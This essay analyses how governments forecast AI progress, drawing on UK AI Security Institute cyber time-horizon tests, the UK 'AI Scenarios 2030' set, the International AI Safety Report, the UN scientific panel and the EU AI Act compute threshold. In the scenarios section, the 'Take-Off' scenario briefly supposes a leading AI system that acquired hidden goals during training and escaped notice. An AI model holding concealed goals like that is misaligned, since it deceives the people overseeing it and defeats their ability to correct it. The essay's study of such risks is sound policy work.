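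The next jump was much larger than the revision. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. By the following May, the institute had seen Claude Mythos Preview complete all of the institute's tasks longer than eight hours, on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires almost five doublings, which would have taken about 23 months at the February rate or 39 months at the November rate, but took about eight months. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at these tasks when it was released, but a slightly better rival would not explain the difference.

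However, the institute has only six tasks longer than eight hours, and few timed human attempts at them. A model that always succeeded at 80% of all cyber tasks of that length and always failed at the rest would still have about a one-in-four chance of passing six such tasks chosen at random (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A perfect record on six tasks is good evidence that a model can do most such tasks, but much weaker evidence of whether its 80% horizon is eight hours or eighty, and the longest task in the suite takes only 12. The institute therefore says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

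The institute also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a limit success rates are too high for the institute to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but a well-funded attacker would not be bound by it. In separate tests on simulated company networks, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably improve with even more. Besides understating what each model can do, the 2.5 million limit probably makes the trend look too slow, because recent models benefit most from extra tokens.

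Those simulated networks are a useful second check because they require a long chain of steps. In one of them, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, which no model had solved before. The networks were small, had no active defenders and gave the model a way in at the start, so these results don't show that it could break into a well-run bank. A model can still improve noticeably between versions that share a name, so a planner who only looks at new releases will miss some of the progress.

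Using METR's data, the institute calculated that the 80% time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR wrote its own tasks, so this is meaningful support for the institute's own results, although both organisations use the same method and test many of the same models.

The institute says that its curve is "not a future prediction" and that the Trends Report "should not be read as a forecast". But it also says that it tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, and preparing for next year's attacks requires some belief about next year's models. Planners who extend the curve are making their own forecast, which no official has approved. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) cites the institute's research to stress the urgency of the agreement. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that cyber capabilities were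 advancing much faster than the government had expected. Neither the Trends Report nor the May post contains a prediction that could be used to check how wrong that expectation was.

### Five scenarios for 2030

In 2023, the Government Office for Science grouped 27 factors that might shape AI's future into five "critical uncertainties": capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. It described two extreme outcomes for each in 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared the outcomes pair by pair and discarded combinations that made little sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. Because they did not vote on likelihood, a scenario's selection is not evidence that it is probable.

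More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed to the scenarios and to a related paper on risks. The office also commissioned a small exercise with members of the public, who cared more about safety than capability. The team worked quickly because the government wanted the project for the AI Safety Summit that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) acknowledges that the team may have missed evidence as a result. The document is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. Even at a doubling time of eight months, a time horizon would have almost quadrupled during those 15 months.

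The Government Office for Science published the replacement on 15 June 2026 under a nearly identical title, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office kept the general method but made the effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty, because how widely people use AI and how many jobs it replaces are different questions. The project team included staff from DSIT and the AI Security Institute. Twelve departments, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, sent people to the workshops, and 16 named outside experts reviewed drafts or gave advice. Most of the experts work at universities and policy institutes, and three, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, work for companies. The office mentions no new exercise with the public. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, signed the foreword. The document states that it is not government policy.

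Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means systems well beyond those of mid-2026. A high score for access means many companies and countries compete and most people can afford the best models.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
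|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, good data and better model designs. Investors lose confidence, employers restrict what AI may do on its own, and job losses stay within a few sectors. Open Frontier has the same slow progress, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones. This helps small businesses and also attackers, who generally outpace defenders. Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe.

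The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score, and in both AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, employers keep people involved in most tasks, unemployment stays stable and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, firms replace staff rather than expand, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Profits flow abroad, so British growth falls even though productivity rises. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, largely because it has automated AI research. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training, and governments caught in an arms race ignore the warnings.

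These pairs are the best feature of the set. A labour ministry that watched only time horizons could not tell Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy, although displacement scores 2 in one and 4 in the other. The two scenarios differ in whether firms use AI to help staff or to replace them, which the institute's cyber tests can't measure.

None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption. All three with a capability score of 3 or more have an adoption score of at least 4. The office admits that laws, habits or restricted access could keep adoption low even if AI were very capable, but a department that works through all five scenarios would never test a policy against that possibility.

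### What changed between the two sets

Four of the 2026 scenarios are based on earlier ones. Slow Burn replaces "AI Disappoints", with its adoption score lowered from 2 to 1. Open Frontier replaces "AI Wild West", with capability lowered from 3 to 1. Transformation Economy replaces "AI Disrupts the Workforce", with adoption raised from 3 to 5 because the office decided that mass job losses require most firms to use AI. Take-Off combines two earlier scenarios about advanced AI going wrong. The published scores are not fully consistent, since Slow Burn has a 2 for access in the annex that lists the changes but a 3 in the scenario itself.

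Augmented Growth, a new scenario in the 2026 set, describes an economic boom with rising wages. The office included it to balance risks and opportunities, reversing its 2023 decision to leave out any largely favourable future. It had made that decision because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. Both sets of scenarios leave out new British policy so that departments can test their own ideas, so a minister could easily conclude that one of the five scenarios turns out well without government action.

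Some of the evidence behind the new scenarios was out of date when they were published. An annex, citing METR's work from 2025, gives a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks that AI can complete. A month before publication, the AI Security Institute, which had a staff member on the project team, had calculated 4.2 months from newer METR data. The introduction to the scenarios also cites growth in task length from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That implies a doubling roughly every three months, although two data points are weak evidence of a trend.

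In the two scenarios where progress continues, AI can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer, and when it reaches that point depends on the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 1.2 hours in February 2026, just over seven doublings short of a working month of 170 hours. If each doubling takes seven months, models would reach a working month in April 2030, but at 4.2 months per doubling they would reach it in August 2028. The office stresses that its scenarios do not simply extend any one benchmark, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, so neither date is a forecast of when AI will do a department's work. But a department that takes 2030 as the date for "continued" progress may be planning for a slowdown.

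### Scenarios or probabilities

The office does not assess how likely each scenario is. It argues that people cannot resolve deep uncertainty by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. That claim is too strong, since the AI Security Institute collected more data between November and May and learned a lot about the pace of progress.

Sarma and colleagues make a better case for scenarios, which they advise planners to structure using forecasts. They point out that an official who knows that some event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change it. Using a scenario at least requires the official to work through the policy's effects. They also warn that planners tend to favour futures that seem comfortable and probable, and argue that tools built for harder cases often work well in easier ones. The record of expert panels supports their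 case. A ministry that had set its priorities by the superforecasters' probabilities in 2022 would have ignored much of the progress that AI made by mid-2025, while one with a scenario of rapid progress would at least have discussed it.

The trouble starts when money is short. Suppose that the Treasury can fund only one of two programmes, each costing £100 million. Retraining would save £400 million in a world like Transformation Economy and nothing in any other. Better cyber defence would save £250 million in a world like Open Frontier and nothing elsewhere. Stress-testing shows that each programme succeeds in one scenario out of five, which is a tie. Retraining is the better choice if

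400 × P(Transformation Economy) > 250 × P(Open Frontier)

that is, if Transformation Economy is more than 0.625 times as likely as Open Frontier. The Treasury doesn't need precise probabilities to settle this. It needs only a rough view of which world is likelier, which the office has declined to give. If one programme did better in all five scenarios, no probabilities would be necessary, but such easy choices are rare in a spending review.

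When scenarios come without probabilities, readers tend to supply their own. The office suggests giving priority to actions that are common to more than one scenario, and anyone who does this by counting scenarios gives each of the five a weight of 20%. Two of them have slow progress, so a slowdown gets 40%, a figure that depends entirely on how the office drew up its list. When the office lowered the capability score of Open Frontier's predecessor from 3 to 1, it moved a fifth of the total weight towards slow progress, just as the institute's measurements were moving the other way. The two sets of scenarios use different scales, but someone counting scenarios would hardly notice.

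The Department of Health and Social Care made its own judgement more openly. When it adapted the scenarios for the health system, it treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In effect, it decided that a slowdown is too unlikely or too harmless to plan for. This may well be right, and the three scenarios it kept put the most strain on a health service. But another department could decide the opposite from the same document, even though McLean wants the scenarios to be a shared baseline across government.

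The office also makes predictions. In its key findings, it describes the market for the most advanced AI as "expected to remain highly concentrated" towards 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier by then. The office evidently thinks that scenario is less likely than the others, or at least less likely than its opposite, but "expected" is not a numerical probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the prediction.

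One can still check whether events stay within the scenarios' range, and both sets appear to have started too low on the abilities that are easiest to measure. At the low end of the 2023 range, AI in 2030 was still limited to "call and response" under human supervision. AI had passed that level by 2026, when the office was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with minimal human help. At the low end of the 2026 range, in the scenario called Slow Burn, models in 2030 complete software and cybersecurity tasks that would take an experienced person days. Yet the office's introduction already mentions early signs that the leading models could manage software tasks lasting weeks. Slow Burn isn't obsolete, because it also describes more reliable systems and wider skills.

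The office sorts its five scenarios into three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. It could give each trajectory a probability without abandoning its method. It says that the scenarios themselves are not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%, and nobody could say at the end of 2030 which one had happened. If the trajectories had sharper boundaries, however, only one could occur, and the AI Security Institute's tests could help show which, provided that the institute keeps adding longer tasks. These probabilities would remain meaningful after the government had acted, because British policy has little influence on how capable American models become. Probabilities for job losses would be harder to score, because the scenarios assume that the government does nothing about such losses.

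## International scientific panels: the AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Two international panels now assess AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain helps to run, covers the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, covers AI's opportunities, risks and effects more broadly but leaves out military uses. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Both panels review existing research and do not test models themselves, so they contribute to forecasting mostly by judging which trends and possibilities governments should take seriously.

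### Who controls the Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit asked for the International AI Safety Report. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, according to the British government's page on the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

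More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio and two lead writers. Specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers adopted comments "where appropriate", so government nominees could request changes but not require them. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the text, though the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views.

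This arrangement is quick, but it gives a lot of influence to one person, Bengio, who has warned publicly about AI for years. The main safeguard is the range of people who can object. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, but also Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, who doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly.

Bengio and colleagues list advisory panel nominees from 29 countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not listed. The list may not be complete, but omitting the country whose companies build most of the leading models would be odd. The report lost little American expertise, since researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton took part and American companies reviewed the draft, but it lacked an American official who could object before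 publication. The other governments committed to less than the word "backed" suggests, because nominating a reviewer does not mean endorsing the result.

Britain has a larger role in the report than any other government. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for the UK's AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The report therefore relies on British ministers' continued interest to keep most of its administrative staff. The Crown also owns the copyright.

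### Who controls the UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the UN panel. The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and recommends a list of 40, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

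The Secretary-General picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and the Assembly then voted on the list as a whole. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, citing his close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine supported the panel but could not reject one nominee without rejecting the other 39, so it abstained.

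The United States did not call for a vote on the panel's creation but opposed the appointment of its members. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote in August 2025. The American delegate could have forced one, as he or she did at the same meeting on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and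 Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and urged the organisation not to regulate AI. This misdescribes the panel's powers, because it cannot regulate anything. Under its mandate it should also avoid prescribing policy, but it has not kept strictly to this. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a move from content moderation to "system architecture" as the most urgent governance shift needed. It also calls a UN-based platform a promising place for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. American officials could cite these statements as evidence that the UN wants a larger role in AI.

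Governments had no right to approve or amend the preliminary report. Staff from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the panel on matters of substance. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, contributed money or in-kind support. Governments can still exert influence through the Assembly. Bengio and Ressa met the Assembly on 19 June, twelve days before publication, and took many questions about the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. There is no evidence that the meeting changed the text. The Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session starting in September 2027, more than a year before the members' terms expire.

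The panel first met in March, held a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, and published its report on 1 July. At a United Nations briefing that day, Ressa said the members had written the report in about a month and a half. It contains inconsistencies that reflect this haste. For example, according to the executive summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. In a later chapter, the figure is roughly 60% since 1940 and applies only to the United States.

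### What each panel expects

The Safety Report's outlook runs to 2030. In its executive summary, Bengio and colleagues call three paths plausible. Progress could slow or stop, for example because data or energy run short. It could also continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They note that developers have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars and are betting that computing power will remain important. The summary does not forecast computing power in FLOP or megawatts.

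For this edition, Bengio's team drew on new OECD scenarios to 2030 and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Bengio writes in the foreword that they wanted to give policymakers a clearer idea of the range of outcomes. Using both is sensible, but the summary gives no probabilities for its three paths. It describes each one as "plausible", so a minister who reads only the summary can't tell whether that means a 5% or a 50% chance.

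These paths closely match the three capability trajectories that the UK's Government Office for Science published four months later, but the two documents are not independent. The AI Security Institute supplied most of the Safety Report's secretariat and had someone on the British scenario team. The OECD is not an independent supplier either, since it also nominated a reviewer to the Safety Report's advisory panel.

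The UN panel takes a different approach to the future. In its section on trajectories it describes three periods and dates none of them:

| Period | What the UN panel expects |
|---|---|
| Short term | Larger models, widespread reasoning models, and early agents doing real tasks |
| Medium term | Models that can reason about cause and effect, networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, and mature tools for inspecting models |
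| Long term | Agents that organise and improve themselves, exponential acceleration, and convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology |

The panel's statement that the field is advancing towards self-improving systems is a forecast, but nobody could show that it was wrong. If no such system exists in 2040, the panel can reply that the long term has not arrived.

The three periods also form a single sequence in which progress never stops. At the United Nations briefing, Bengio gave reporters a more careful account than his panel had published. He knew of no evidence of a plateau but said that companies could stall the next month, that the current trend might continue, or that AI might start to improve itself. He called the last of these "just one plausible scenario" and described himself as agnostic about it. The panel says that a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data hampers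 steady progress, but in the same section it finds that improvement has not slowed and may be accelerating. It does not explain how both can be true.

The numbers in the section all describe the recent past or the current year, and the United Nations panel does not forecast compute. Using Epoch's data, the panel puts growth in Epoch's capability index at 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 since. It reports that METR's time horizon has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before. Combined capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle rises from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026, or about 72% a year. If that growth continued, the five companies would be spending nearly $7 trillion in 2030, roughly 6% of the world's current annual output. Growth probably has to slow before then, and a forecast of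 compute is largely a judgement about when.

The panel comes closest to a checkable prediction in its executive summary, where it cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. It says that if this continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The doubling time can be used to estimate when "soon" is for a 40-hour working week. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so a 40-hour task was about 1.7 doublings away. That takes about seven months at the faster rate and twelve at the slower one, which gives September 2026 to February 2027. Faisal's report that the leading models can now finish about a week's work would fall inside that range, although METR has since changed its tasks. If the panel had published these dates in July, it would already have the start of a track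 record.

### What consensus costs

Ressa told reporters that the preliminary report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and that the findings that remained were the minimum on which everyone agreed. The National also reports her saying that the panel was deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. The published disclaimer describes agreement more loosely, claiming a "broad consensus" and adding that no member is expected to endorse every point.

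Such a rule can mislead a planner even if every member is honest and well informed. Suppose that 30 of the 40 members put the chance that AI will automate most AI research by the end of 2028 at 10%, and the other ten put it at 60%. The average is 22.5%, but the strongest warning that all 40 could sign is "at least 10%". A ministry that would pay for precautions at 20% would do nothing if it relied on that warning, though it would have acted if it had seen the average. A reader also couldn't tell this panel from one whose members all said 10%. If the members instead published their individual probabilities without names, as forecasting researchers routinely do, they would avoid the problem and have to agree only on the question.

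The panel says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement. In practice, it lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, biological weapons and the environmental effects of AI. The list omits future capabilities, although Bengio told reporters that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five years, two years or even six months. The report contains no named dissents and no count of how many members held each view. When the Assembly appointed the members, the British delegate urged them to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. In the account of its process, the panel describes its meetings and staff but not how it settled disputes.

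The panel is more forthcoming about disagreement in its chapter on the economy. It cites estimates of AI's contribution to productivity that start below 1% over ten years, others that put economic output 5% to 7% higher over the same period, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also cites a large survey in which the median economist expected American productivity to grow by 1.2% a year by 2030, or by up to 2% if AI advanced rapidly. (The main text attributes the whole 1.2% to AI, while a footnote gives it as productivity growth from all causes. Both cannot be right.)

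According to that footnote, most of the disagreement in the survey remained when experts considered the same scenario for AI progress, because they differed over how labour markets would absorb the technology. At the briefing Bengio gave the opposite explanation, that economists typically disagree because they picture AI's future differently. The difference matters to a finance ministry because better forecasts of AI capability would settle much of the argument about growth only if Bengio is right. If the footnote's explanation is right, and it at least rests on a measurement, the ministry would do better to pay for research on how firms and workers respond.

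The Safety Report has a different weakness, which is that the procedure Bengio's team describes gives reviewers no formal way to record a dissent. The team does not need unanimity, so it can include a possibility that many reviewers reject, but readers have to trust the writers to represent the losing side fairly. The two panels are also less independent of each other than their separate mandates imply. Like Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel, and both advised on the Safety Report, which the UN panel cites repeatedly. A government that finds the same claim in both should give it somewhat more weight than a claim from one source, but much less than a claim from two independent sources.

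### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments much more power over its text. Scientists write the long assessment, but member governments' delegates must agree by consensus on each line of its Summary for Policymakers. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters.

Governments find it hard to dispute a sentence they have approved. In August 2021 IPCC delegates, including those of Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States, accepted that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. Governments have not approved either AI panel's report in this way. A government can dismiss the Safety Report as the work of its writers and the UN report as the work of 40 individuals, and the disclaimers in both would support that argument.

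But delegates also use the procedure to protect themselves. At a session in Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary, although the material stayed in the underlying report. When an AFP reporter asked Bengio whether his panel should make recommendations, he cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries. He said people who had seen it had advised the UN to separate the science from the discussion of what countries want.

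Most of the delay comes from drafting and several rounds of review. The 2021 approval session lasted about two weeks, but the authors had been working since 2018 and had stopped accepting new research in January 2021. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 8% in two weeks. Governments could therefore approve a two-page summary of AI trends without making it badly out of date, if they started from a finished draft and had a firm deadline.

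The veto is a bigger obstacle than the delay. Under a consensus rule, the United States could block any sentence about American companies or compute, and the UN panel estimates that the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. If American delegates stayed away, the others could approve the text, but the government whose acceptance matters most would not be bound by it. The climate panel's procedure works because nearly every government accepts, even if reluctantly, that the panel should exist, whereas the United States voted against the UN's AI panel before the panel had held a meeting.

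The AI panels could more easily copy how climate scientists express uncertainty. In the climate panel's reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Authors can agree on one of these terms without agreeing on an exact figure, and scorers can later check how often the "likely" events occurred. If the UN panel had attached such a term and a date to each stage of its trajectory, its members would probably have found out quickly how much of it they agreed on.

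### A year between reports

The two full editions of the Safety Report appeared 13 months apart. Capital FM describes the UN panel's next report, due in 2027, as its first comprehensive assessment. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, it will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027. That leaves ten months between the UN's first two reports. Readers can use the UN panel's range of doubling times to calculate how much time horizons would grow between reports.

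| Time since the last report | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 10 months (UN panel) | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 13 months (Safety Report) | 3.6 times | 9.5 times |

Some figures were already out of date when they were published. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an 80% time horizon of about 1.2 hours, meaning that it succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person that long. If "reliably" meant a success rate of about 80%, this was more than double the published figure. Ressa said that the numbers in the UN report ran through May.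 However, the labels on the report's chart of METR's time horizons stop at four hours, which suggests that the data end before Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% time horizon was 12 hours.

Bengio's team recognised the problem and published an early update in October 2025, between the two editions. Such an update can correct the numbers that go out of date fastest without reopening the whole text, and even one every six months would cut the growth between reports from as much as 9.5 times to 2.8 times. But someone still has to decide whether each new result belongs in it. The panels could reduce that work by agreeing once a year on which measurements to follow and how to present them, then letting their secretariats fill in new values each month. Both mistakes and corrections would spread faster. After METR removed the error from its calculation in March 2026, a monthly table would have shown the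 lower figures within weeks.

The UN panel can already publish between annual reports. Its co-chairs may update governments up to twice a year under the General Assembly resolution, though these sessions concern the panel's work and the governments' views of it. The panel may also issue thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary. The subjects it has named so far include the environment, child safety, governance instruments, space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. None is on the growth of compute or capabilities. A brief on that subject would go out of date soonest, which is also why governments most need one. The list is open-ended, so the members could add the subject without asking the Assembly.

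## The European Union's compute threshold: a forecast written into law

The European Union decides which AI models need the strictest supervision mainly by how much computation was used to train them. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots, is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

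The threshold dates from 2023 and has no expiry date. It works only if the number of models above the line stays small enough for the Commission to supervise and 10²⁵ FLOP continues to mark roughly the level of capability that worried legislators. Legislators assumed both, but nobody attached a probability or a date to either assumption, so nobody can score them as forecasts.

### The arithmetic of a fixed line

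Suppose that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year. A threshold set level with the largest run would stand at one fifth of it after a year and one twenty-fifth after two. In general, if the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

threshold ÷ largest run = 1 / gᵗ

The EU's threshold was already below the frontier when legislators chose it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* puts the training compute of the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the threshold. If the compute of the largest training run kept growing fivefold each year, it would be 625 times the threshold by the end of 2026.

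The growth rate is uncertain, and small differences compound. The same work cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year over the past decade, or 16 to 25 times over two years. It also uses two estimates of growth in all computing for AI, 3.4 and 6.3 times a year, which would give two-year factors of 12 and 40. Growth is also uneven. The largest 2024 model in Epoch's database, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than Gemini Ultra. By April 2025, two models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

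The second assumption depends on algorithms. If they become three times as efficient each year, developers need a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. After two years, matching a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 10²⁵ / 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model as capable as those that worried legislators would then be far below the threshold.

This rate is harder to measure than the growth of training runs because nobody observes it directly. Researchers must infer it from models that differ in size, data and training method, and the estimate can depend on which test they use. After two years, the figure would be 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency only doubled each year, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP if it rose fivefold each year.

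Larger training runs push more models over the compute threshold, which is a reason to raise it, while better algorithms let capable models stay below it, which is a reason to lower it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. The right choice depends on why a model is dangerous. If the danger lies in what a model can do, the threshold should fall as the same capabilities take less compute to reach, but if it lies in a model being more powerful than any that companies and regulators have experience with, the threshold should rise as frontier models use more compute.

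Even a well-chosen threshold would be incomplete, because it covers only the computing used in training. Extra computing at the time of use also improved results in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

### How many models will cross the line

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* in April 2025. Kumar did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research organisation where Manning works. The Commission does not appear to have published a forecast of its own.

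Kumar and Manning first projected how much computing power the world would use for AI. They gave the growth estimate of 3.4 times a year, which came from an analysis of chip supply and use, three times the weight of the historical rate of 6.3. The result was

0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1 times a year

They acknowledged that the weights were subjective. They then assumed that training released models would take 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the following two years, with the rest going to experiments and to running models for users. They also assumed that the largest model each year would take between 5% and 50% of the training compute. They divided the total among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest typically took about 90%. Finally, they ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values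 for the uncertain inputs.

The table gives the median number of models above each threshold and the range containing the middle 90% of the simulations. The counts are cumulative.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
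| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% ranges. This is weaker support than it seems, because they took the simulation's main inputs from data that included the same years. The check on the EU's threshold also rests on a single year, since no model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP before 2023. The range for that year was 0 to 5 models, and the actual number was 4.

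The early results were close to the forecast. Epoch counted 24 models above the threshold at the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025. At that pace, the total would have reached about 45 by December, matching the forecast's median.

Later counts are much harder to use. Epoch's count of 33 disclosed models is only slightly higher than its April 2025 count. *Epoch AI May 7 Data*, a second-hand report, puts Epoch's count at more than 30 in May 2026. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, from the same website, gives 12 "notable" models a month earlier. Twelve can't be the full total if Epoch had already found twice as many by the end of 2024. A total just above 30 in May 2026 would be at or below the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025.

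That could mean that Kumar and Manning expected too many models or, more likely, that Epoch's count is missing the closed frontier models of 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, in April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The median forecast is that 32 will do so during the year. The Commission could settle the question by publishing its own count, because it can demand information from developers that Epoch cannot.

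The number of models the Commission has to supervise will differ from any of these totals. Some models are never offered in Europe, and image and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose. Kumar and Manning worried that companies modifying other developers' models could increase the number. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, however, a company takes on the systemic-risk duties only if its modification uses more than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, assumed that no existing modification used that much.

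The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Under the median forecast, there would be about two models for each of them at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028. The unit can concentrate on the newest models and ignore most of the old ones, but then which models are supervised depends mostly on its staff's choices rather than on the threshold.

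### Who can change the number

Only the Commission can amend the threshold. It would do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that lets it change non-essential parts of a law without reopening the whole text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act but can't rewrite it. The AI Office can prepare a change but can't adopt one on its own.

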